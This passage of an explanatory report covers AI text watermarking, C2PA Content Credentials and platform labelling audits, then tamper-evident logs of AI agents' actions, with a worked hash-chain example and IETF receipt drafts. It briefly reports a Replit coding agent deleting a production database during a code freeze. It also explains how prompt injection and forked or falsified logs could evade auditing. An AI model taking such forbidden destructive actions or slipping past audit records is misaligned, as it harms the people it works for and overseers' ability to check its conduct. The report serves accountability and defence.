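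In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. Some critics argued that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. According to Uuk's summary of a Euractiv report, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts. Anthropic cited a Google DeepMind test that found no significant difference between Gemini users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Bontcheva and Anthropic both have an interest in the answer, but the watermark's design supports them. The key only determines choices that would otherwise be made at random, so it does not favour worse words.

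The objection about what the mark means is harder to answer. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) pointed out that Claude's watermark can flag text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Stan also noted that a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor takes responsibility for it. Anthropic answered that proofread text contains few words that Claude chose, often too few for the watermark to register. That is true of light corrections, but the company also accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and warns on its help page that proofread or translated work may carry the mark.

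The two halves of Stan's comparison concern different duties. The invisible mark records that AI took part, and the visible label warns readers about text for which nobody has taken responsibility. A reader who sees only "AI", or no label, cannot tell whether the labelling concerns AI involvement or responsibility for the text. Jia and colleagues argue that whether an item counts as synthetic depends on the claim at issue. If AI has sharpened the sky in a photograph of a protest, the photograph may still be good evidence of how many people attended.

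The EU's icons partly address this objection. One reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified". In user tests across several member states, people found icons with such words clearer than icons without them. But "modified" still covers both a sharpened sky and a replaced face, so the code encourages deployers to add a second layer that explains what AI changed.

Labels can also put honest publishers at a disadvantage, because a publisher who labels a harmless AI illustration may lose readers to one who does not. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted by POLITICO in Uuk's summary, pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Bontcheva and colleagues state, however, that disclosure is not intended to tell people whether content is trustworthy.

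By early December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models, although six of them may not carry it reliably when a developer changes certain settings. The text detector was still in private preview for regulators, the media, researchers, educational organisations and selected companies. A university could apply to test a student's essay for Claude's watermark, but the student could not run the same test.

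## What cameras, platforms and viewers do with Content Credentials

A signature on a picture is useful to viewers only if it is still there when the picture reaches them. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that signs its pictures. The picture desk crops it, the publishing system stores it, somebody uploads it to a social network, and the network shows it to a reader. If each of these four steps preserves the credentials on 90% of the signed pictures it receives, about 66% reach readers with their credentials. If each step preserves them on only half, about 6% do.

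### Cameras and phones that sign

The August 2026 Women's Agenda article *Phones could soon prove photos are real* lists Nikon, Sony and Canon among the brands that have started using C2PA in their cameras, although Nikon's signing service was still suspended that month. Google added C2PA to its phone cameras in 2025. The Pixel 10 signs photographs by default, which matters because few people will look for a setting that only helps if someone later disputes a picture.

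Support for video came later. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), the Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) reports that Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support, the PXW-Z300, in 2025. Sony has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras.

Apple chose to build its own system. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA systems sign a picture only after the device's software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can change the picture before it is signed. Apple also objects that viewers can't detect a failure later in the chain of edits, and that credentials can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which may endanger photographers working in dangerous conditions.

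Reference Image is opt-in and works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The phone keeps the signed raw data as a "digital negative". To make a viewable picture, it sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check the sensor's signature, do minimal processing and sign the result. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone.

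The Nikon flaw and Buchanan's attack on Android phones both support Apple's first objection. But Apple's system doesn't record edits. If the picture desk crops the flood photograph, a reader has to compare the crop with a separate Reference Image. Gregory notes that users can switch between the two versions on the phone, while Apple has so far only promised viewers from other companies. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A platform that wants to recognise signed photographs from all major phones will now have to support two systems.

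### Editing and broadcasting

Adobe's programs can add the crop to the picture's signed history. For video, Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but that other editing programs do not, particularly the specialist ones newsrooms use. A broadcaster also needs support in its archive software, video servers and encoders, and eventually in the broadcast signal and the television set. Adoption is further along for photographs, and a growing share of those reaching broadcasters have credentials.

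Kodera's column covers a summit on media provenance that the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. It lists five tasks for broadcasters:

1. Sign material when recording it.
2. Sign with the organisation's identity.
3. Check what the publishing system preserves.
4. Make C2PA support a condition when buying equipment.
5. Measure what share of credentials survives the workflow.

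The last task would give a newsroom real figures for the first two steps of the flood picture's journey.

Kodera argues that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but its main task now is to sign genuine material, because AI video has become so hard to tell from real footage. The column links this change to the war in Ukraine, where the public broadcaster had to decide how to respond to AI disinformation.

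The British government has the same aim. On 6 October 2026, its Government Communications service announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks, so that people could confirm it came from the government. The service suggests checking files with Adobe's Inspect tool, which reported the Nikon forgery as valid in the UMBC team's test. Few people will check an ordinary post on a separate website, so the trial will probably help journalists and fact-checkers more than the general public. They will also need a copy that still has its credentials, which they may not get from a social network.

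### What happens on upload

Social networks usually resize and compress uploads. To keep the signed history, a platform would have to sign a new manifest for the new file, as editing software does. Most platforms discard the manifest instead, though some first read it to decide whether to add their own AI label.

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its credentials identified it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to open the description to see this. One clip per platform is too few to estimate how often platforms label AI-generated videos, but the removal on all eight is strong evidence that platforms did not preserve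 credentials on video at the time.

Platforms also differ in how they display credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) compares how several platforms showed one AI image that had received its credentials in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically added a "Cr" icon that opened the provenance details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, an AI label appeared only after the person posting the image chose to disclose the use of AI.

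Labelling AI content doesn't show readers that the flood photograph is genuine. If a platform reads credentials only to find AI content and then deletes them, readers can't tell a genuine signed photograph from an unsigned one. The photographer then has little reason to sign, at least for social media.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading supporter of C2PA, acknowledged in October 2025 that platforms displayed C2PA data inconsistently. He told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, and he predicted that more would display it in the coming months.

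### Counting the labels

Larger audits have since tested that prediction, all using AI-generated material. They show how platforms treat marked AI output, but none measured what happens to a signed camera photograph.

| Audit | What the testers uploaded | Platforms | Share that received an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 of 8 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | AI images and videos in 516 posts | 5 | 33% |
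| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 AI images and videos | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Output from 10 AI tools | 4 | 61% |

Indicator posted to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in both of its audits. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of posts in the second audit. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, so Parsons's prediction was partly right.

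Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with AI output that contained standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The rise from the earlier team's 33% cannot all count as progress, because the two teams used different generators and partly different platforms. The paper appeared before the EU's grace period for existing generators ended in December.

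The team also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. A lower rate than for the test uploads is unsurprising, because those all contained a signal, whereas a deepfake in circulation may have lost its signal or come from a tool that never added one. The team's definition of a deepfake also covers realistic fakes made by older means, such as game footage, which no AI generator would have marked.

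Platforms now add more of the labels themselves, but TikTok still labelled few posts in an August 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. The audit studied accounts that post AI content automatically, and found that the accounts' owners had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%.

### Why platforms miss marked files

Some labelling failures occur because a platform cannot read the format in which an AI tool recorded its involvement. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta's AI tool used ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's manifests, which are more complex than OpenAI's. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from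 OpenAI correctly, so these platforms can label AI content when they support the format used to record it.

IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. Platforms could also read both. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately if they prioritize it. They may have a commercial reason not to, since AI labels tend to reduce engagement.

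In July 2026 TikTok announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, which gives it some influence over the standard. According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated. That figure combines labels based on Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' disclosures. Without the total number of AI videos, nobody can tell what share TikTok missed. A seat on the committee is weak evidence of good practice, since Meta already had one when Indicator found that images and videos from meta.ai appeared to lack Content Credentials, and when Instagram finished last in the March audit.

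### Whether credentials change trust

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on viewers. In late 2024, 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway each saw six previews of news articles. Three came from an outlet highly trusted in their country, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun. The picture had no credentials, a Content Credentials logo, basic source details, or a full panel with the verification and editing history, assigned at random.

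People who saw provenance information rated the pictures as more transparent and credible, and they trusted the news source more. An earlier internal BBC study found that the labels increased trust among 83% of participants, but it covered only the BBC's site.

These results are encouraging for publishers that want to be trusted, but they don't show that credentials help people recognise fakes. Trattner and colleagues used only stock and editorial images, mostly with neutral articles about finance, and filled in some of the provenance details themselves. A forged picture with the same label might have gained just as much trust. The label also appeared directly under each picture, where participants could hardly miss it. A credential that readers must tap to open would probably have less effect.

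An earlier experiment did include misleading content. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then to rate them again with provenance information added. According to Trattner and colleagues, the information helped people detect manipulative content but also lowered their trust in credible sources. Participants always saw the plain feed first, so seeing the same posts twice may explain part of the change.

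Labels that disclose the use of AI can also lower trust in accurate material. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of a representative sample of British adults saw a text labeled as AI-generated. They rated it less accurate than the other half did, though the label had little wider effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study in which labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

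### What people infer from a missing label

If a platform labels only some AI content, viewers may take the rest as genuine. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and first found it with warnings on disputed news, where items without a warning gained credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite similar findings that AI labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

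Incomplete labelling could therefore do harm as well as good. In the upload test, platforms left 39% of marked AI items unlabelled, and those items may have looked more credible beside the labelled ones. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in a real feed.

Another experiment suggests that a mixture of labels can also lower trust in honest material. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to AI or to a person. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, and most social media feeds now contain a similar mixture.

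### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to deny genuine evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how it could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order could claim that someone had cloned the voice. Even if the judges don't believe the claim, it could help the commander, because the prosecution may have to spend time and money proving that the recording is authentic.

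The problem is older than generative AI. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy recording about fifteen years ago, partly because people were claiming real footage from Syria was false. AI has made such claims easier to believe. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a picture of a charred body that circulated at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some observers dismissed it as an AI fake, and the doubts had spread widely before several experts judged it to be probably real.

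A signed original can help to answer such a claim, because the accuser must explain how a fake got a valid signature, but some people will not care. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, analysed comments on a tweet with a recording that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Another 16.4% accepted the recording but disputed the story told with it, and the study concludes that people judged mainly by source and political sympathy. This is one tweet, and people who comment may be more partisan than those who only read, but the result suggests that a credential would not settle an argument in which few people are asking about authenticity.

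The NSA and its partners expect that wide adoption of Content Credentials could make the public suspicious of unsigned media. That suspicion may strengthen the liar's dividend, because a government could dismiss a witness's video for lacking credentials, even if a platform had removed them.

### Privacy and the safety of sources

The witness may have good reasons not to sign, since the name, time or location in a manifest could help the police identify someone who filmed them. World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, acknowledges that its tools could contribute to human rights violations and that governments could misuse them. The study also mentions loss of control over personal information and forced suppression of speech.

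C2PA mainly replies that people choose whether to use credentials and what to include. The standard also allows some data to be redacted, and the rules for attaching a person's verified identity are separate from the core standard. The World Privacy Forum answers that users can't redact every type of data, that some redacted information may remain accessible, and that companies may build products that ignore the privacy guidance. Choice also protects people less if editors, courts or platforms begin to demand credentials, because a source who refuses may not be believed.

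WITNESS has argued for years that a picture should be verifiable without its maker's name. Gregory, who helped to write C2PA's guiding principles, praises Apple for this part of its design. But an anonymous signature shows only that a real camera took the picture. It doesn't put a known photographer's reputation behind the picture, which was heise's answer to the problem of someone photographing a screen. A newsroom can provide some anonymity and some reputation by signing with the organisation's identity and leaving out the photographer's name.

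### Cost and certificates

Cost is one of the things broadcasters, publishers and news agencies ask about most often, according to IPTC (2026). Besides the signing software, a broadcaster may have to pay to replace or update every system between the camera and the transmitter. The benefit is small until platforms display the Content Credentials.

Small makers of cameras and apps also need certificates that validators will trust. In its July 2026 guidance, C2PA warned of a queue for the conformance programme. A maker outside the programme can still declare that its product follows the standard, and C2PA advises buyers to ask such makers for a demonstration. But other companies' software may fail to read the product's credentials correctly or show the signer as unrecognised. A small company could therefore follow the standard fully and still produce signatures that look less trustworthy than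 a large competitor's.

### Barriers to using detectors

Detectors are often hard to access. OpenAI had built a detector for Sora's invisible marks by October 2025, but kept it for internal use. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that Meta and TikTok introduced AI content detectors around the summer of 2026. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no dedicated public detector at seven of the AI providers it checked, apparently in breach of the law. Among the providers that did offer a detector, only one had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

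Wrongly flagging a real photograph as AI-generated harms a particular person, whereas a missing credential usually gives viewers no new information. NewsGuard tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the war between the United States and Iran in spring 2026. ScamAI classified six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, but a detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic photographs would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. NewsGuard notes that such errors unfairly malign the people who posted the real pictures.

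The law gives platforms little guidance on who should bear that risk. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, does not specify which detection methods they should use or how to handle mislabelling. A cautious platform may therefore label only files that contain a recognised mark, which avoids most false accusations but misses any fake whose maker removed the mark.

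## The Agent Flight Recorder and signed logs of agents' actions

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. An investigator would want to know which command ran, which automatic check it went through and whether a person approved it. An ordinary log may contain the answers, but the operator can edit it and may have a reason to.

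In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) cite this incident as a reason to build logs that outsiders can check. A camera signs one picture at a time, but an agent may take thousands of actions over hours or days, so its log has to protect the order of the entries as well as their content. Their contribution is to combine old techniques in a working prototype for agents. Two of the three work at a research institute for cryptoeconomics, so they have a professional interest in blockchains, which the design uses.

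### The eight fields of an entry

The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields. The examples below use a hypothetical agent that emails a report to a client.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Email the report to the client |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks, their verdicts and the policy version | Attachment rule: ask a person |
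| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and when | A manager approved at 10:02 |
| Execution | The exact command or call that ran | The email call, with address and file |
| Effects | The result, change or error | The mail server accepted the email |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results the agent used, with hashes, and whether it was working in a test or live system | Hash of the report, live system |
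| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Hash of the email tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | A scheduling agent, one email only |

Intent and execution are separate because the harness may run something other than what the model proposed. The context field helps investigators trace prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent reads. An investigator who finds the malicious document can search for its hash and see which later actions drew on it.

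Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The log therefore shows what an agent proposed and did, but not why. If the harness simply writes "approved" in the approval field, that doesn't prove anyone approved the action, so they recommend that the approver sign the specific action.

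The full content of an event, called the payload, goes into separate storage, which can be encrypted. The protected log contains a short record with the payload's hash, a sequence number, the tool's name, the time and the hash of the previous record.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and published roots

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy version shows how the parts fit together. Let H(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + 3b. This would be useless for security, because anyone could find other numbers that give the same result. Suppose also that each possible content of an entry has a code number. A log of three entries then looks like this:

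| Entry | Content | Code | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the report | 11 | 00 | 77 |
| 2 | Manager approves sending it to the client | 24 | 77 | 99 |
| 3 | Agent emails it to the client | 35 | 99 | 42 |

Entry 2's hash, for example, comes from 7 × 24 + 3 × 77 = 399, which ends in 99. In a hash chain like this one, each entry contains the previous entry's hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

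A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a batch in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With three entries, the recorder uses the last one twice:

- H(77, 99) = 36
- H(42, 42) = 20
- H(36, 20) = 12, the root

The tree lets the operator prove that an entry belongs to the batch without showing the other entries. To check entry 2, an auditor needs only that entry and the hashes 77 and 20. The auditor computes 99 from the entry, combines it with 77 to get 36, and combines that with 20 to get 12. The same check requires seven hashes for a batch of 100 entries and ten for a batch of 1,000.

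Each batch is an epoch. The recorder links the epochs with the formula

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

where M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, R_{t-1} is the previous epoch root, and || means that the recorder joins the two end to end before hashing them. The first epoch has no predecessor, so it uses zeros, and R_0 = H(12, 0) = 84. Because each epoch root depends on the one before, nobody can remove a whole epoch without leaving a gap.

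Finally, in a step called anchoring, the recorder publishes the epoch root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single party can rewrite. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte root and a link to the previous root, so the blockchain reveals nothing about what the entries contain.

### Editing, deleting and forking the log

Suppose somebody edits entry 2 so that the manager appears to have approved sending the report to a rival firm (code 25). The entry's hash becomes 06, but entry 3 still contains 99, so the hash chain exposes the edit.

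If somebody deletes entry 3 instead, entries 1 and 2 still form an intact chain, because no later entry refers to the missing one. The deletion still shows in the Merkle root, because the two remaining entries give a root of 36 and the recorder stored 12 when it closed the batch.

A dishonest operator could also keep two complete versions of the log, which is called a fork. In the second version, the manager approves the rival (25) and the agent emails the rival (36). Its hashes are 77, 06 and 70, its Merkle root is 99 and its epoch root is 93. Both versions are internally consistent, so the operator could show one to the client and the other to an auditor. The second version can be detected only by comparing its epoch root with the one published on the blockchain, which is 84.

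Publishing the root also matters for edits and deletions, because an attacker who controls the computer can recompute every later hash after an edit and replace the stored root after a deletion. The altered log would then be as internally consistent as a fork, and only a root stored where the attacker can't change it would expose the tampering.

### Detection and cost in the tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues made each type of change at ten places in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They tested the layers cumulatively, so each column below includes the protection in the columns to its left.

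| Change | No hash chain | Hash chain | Merkle tree | Published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false positives. The hash chain caught nine changes out of ten (90%), missing the one to the final entry. It would miss only one in 10,000 changes made at random positions in this log, but an attacker who has just done something harmful may care most about the final entry. The 100% figures in the Merkle column apply only if the attacker does not change the stored roots.

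Because two hashes either match or do not, the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper's summary describes them as added overhead. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the extra fields added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. At the end of each 100-event batch, building the tree and signing the blockchain transaction took about 30 milliseconds. This is still short compared with many tool calls, and a deployed system could submit the transaction in the background.

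To measure overhead, Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a language model fixes software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The runs contained only 38 events, with no approvals or delegations, and the team did not use them to test tampering.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on a test network for Base, a cheaper blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They measured the computation each transaction needed and multiplied it by assumed fees. The table gives the projected cost for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second.

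| Events per batch | Time between published roots | Cheaper blockchain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Price is unlikely to be the main barrier. Fees fluctuate, but even if those on the cheaper network rose tenfold, anchoring in batches of 100 would cost $23 per 100,000 events.

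The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured field returned only the relevant one. An unsigned log with the same fields would be just as easy to search.

### When a blockchain is worth using

A company that only wants to audit itself can use a hash chain and write-once storage. Two companies that trust the same timestamp authority can send it their roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. They did not build the alternatives, so their tests do not show how a blockchain's performance compares.

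Even with a blockchain, the auditor must know which account belongs to the recorder, and the operator has to announce this separately. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could anchor two versions from two accounts and later choose the more convenient one. If the operator anchors two roots for the same epoch from the announced account, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

The auditor also needs the log entries. If the operator loses or withholds them, the published root still proves that a log existed, but the auditor cannot recover the entries from it. The parties therefore have to agree in advance who stores copies and who may see them.

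### Missing events and compromised computers

Completeness is explicitly not a goal of the Agent Flight Recorder. If the agent in the example sends a second email without going through the recorder, the log still has three valid entries and the published root is still 84. The links between epochs can expose a missing batch, but not an event that was never added to a batch. As in Zhao's example, an auditor would need a second writer to find such an event.

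Entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer cannot be trusted either. The attacker can make the recorder log false events, and their hashes and published roots will still be valid. Nikon's camera had a similar weakness, since it correctly signed pictures it had not taken.

An attacker can also rewrite entries from just before the takeover if the recorder has not yet published their root. With batches of 100 and one event per second, that covers up to 100 seconds of entries. The period grows if the operator delays publication or the blockchain goes down, because the agent keeps working in the meantime. Outsiders could notice late roots, but only if someone monitors for them.

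Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the operator had not replaced the recorder with a version that skips events. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but an attacker might still steal the processor's key or find a way around the protected area. The prototype does not include this protection.

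### Competing formats

Many companies have proposed their own formats for signed logs of agents' actions through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes one such format and cites seven others. In these formats, a log entry is usually called a receipt.

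The proposals differ in what they protect. Sahu's receipts are signed and hash-chained, auditors can check them offline, and operators need not publish a root. This suits networks with no internet connection, but without a published root, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the operator has deleted the latest entries. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) focuses on whether a policy allowed or denied each action.

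*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the recorder to log a denial before the action would have run, because a denial logged afterwards does not prove that anything stopped the action. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent.

These three drafts come from the companies kriya native, ScopeBlind and CyberSecAI. A fourth draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), comes from NordenSoft. All four are individual drafts that no IETF working group has adopted. Sharif and Toraman list "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is only what they hope for.

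Commercial interests are visible in the details. Farley defines six types of receipt, whose names begin with "protectmcp", "blindllm" or "scopeblind" (the company's name). Two of them record the results of contests and debates between AI agents, which few auditors will need. Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already uses kriya native's format, and admits that one awkward rule in it reflects existing practice.

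The formats also differ in which bytes they hash. Most use JSON, a text format in which the same data can be written in several ways. If two programs write the fields in a different order, they get different hashes. Most of the proposals rewrite each record in a standard way before hashing it, while Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as written, including its signature. A program that checks one type of chain would report a valid chain of another type as broken. Farley's format has an older and a newer form, whose signatures cover different bytes.

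Developers ran into this problem when they tried to connect their systems at a July 2026 event. According to slides from the IETF (2026), seven parties took part, and each had its own way to turn a record into bytes and then into an identifier. One learned "the hard way" that it had to hash the raw bytes of an identifier, not their written form. Steven Mih, who presented the results, proposed a common rule for turning records into identifiers. Mih also has a receipt format to promote, but the proposal would leave the content of receipts to others.

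Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Evidence Chains*, assumes that companies will issue different kinds of receipts and proposes a way to combine them. That could help an auditor who already has several kinds, but it adds another specification to implement.

### What the IETF has adopted

The IETF has made more progress on general tools than on agent logs. In 2026 it published standards for transparency services, which add signed statements to a public log and return proof that each statement was added. An agent's operator could use such a service instead of a blockchain. In July, the working group behind these standards was still deciding whether to wind down or take on new work, including agent records.

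No group dedicated to the problem has formed yet. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to set one up, but the IETF declined on 6 July. Kühlewind had proposed a common data model for audit records and a way to link records from different services.

Work on agent identity is further along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), became a working-group document in September. Their employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. The July version required tamper-evident audit records that show at least the agent's identity, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. It did not specify a format, so two companies could both comply and still be unable to read each other's logs.

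### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sharif's draft, dated three weeks after that change took effect, still gives August 2026 as the start date, so companies choosing a log format have more time than such proposals suggest.

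The article will probably increase logging more than signing. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not require cryptographic protection, so an operator may be able to comply with a log it can edit. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category.

### Managing the keys

Whoever has the signing key can write a false history. Sahu warns that someone who steals the key could invent a whole log, or edit an old one and sign it again from that point on. If the operator has already published roots of the log on a blockchain, the damage is limited, because the thief cannot change them.

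The key should therefore belong to the software that controls the agent's tool calls, not to the agent. Sahu also recommends a separate log for each signer, since two programs that write to one chain at the same time can break it. A company with hundreds of agents may then have hundreds of keys to protect and replace. Auditors need a reliable list of the public keys from outside the logs, because otherwise a forger could supply a forged log with a matching key.

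A receipt in Farley's format can also name an outside authority that supposedly confirmed something, such as the right to use certain data. Farley tells auditors to count this confirmation as independent only if the authority signed it with its own key and the auditors obtained that key separately.

### Privacy of the logged content

An agent's log can contain customers' messages, passwords and business plans, and auditors may keep it for years. Sahu advises companies to record hashes, counts and decisions instead of the content. Hashing protects long documents well, but it doesn't protect values with few possibilities, such as phone numbers, because someone who has the hash can hash every possible number until one matches.

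The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each payload with its own key. A master secret generates a key for each epoch, and the epoch key generates a key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read only those events. But a court that obtains an epoch key can read every event in that epoch, so the scheme protects privacy only when the auditor accepts limited access.

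Deletion is difficult as well, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the deleted content with a "tombstone", which preserves the chain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the operator can leave the encrypted payload in place and destroy the key. Destroying only the event's key is not enough, because the epoch key can regenerate it. By the same reasoning, the master secret can regenerate the epoch key, so the operator would also have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt whatever it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law.

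Privacy is even harder to protect when several companies' agents work together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The fault could lie with the agent of the user, the booking agency or the airline. Each party would keep its own records and attach a shared identifier, so that an auditor could match them to find out which agent was at fault.

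The same identifier would let the companies trace the user's activity across services, and could reveal which other agents took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. Even a published hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. A competitor who knew which blockchain account belonged to a company's recorder could estimate how busy the company's agents were from how often new roots appeared.

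## The Hearsay experiment on whether an agent's log is complete

A signature can prove that nobody has changed a log's entries, but a log that never recorded an event passes the same checks. Dai and colleagues tested three ways to check whether an agent's log is true and complete: a seal (a hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own log), a careful reader, and a second writer outside the harness. Only the second writer found most of the false and missing entries without raising many false alarms.

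The experiment used 14 programming tasks, each limited to seven minutes. Eight recreated faults that had caused incidents in real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. The experiment ran the tasks in five harnesses: the products aider, cline and opencode, and the research tools SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted every task twice in all five harnesses, for 140 runs per model. GPT-5.5 ran in three of the harnesses, for 84 runs.

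### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

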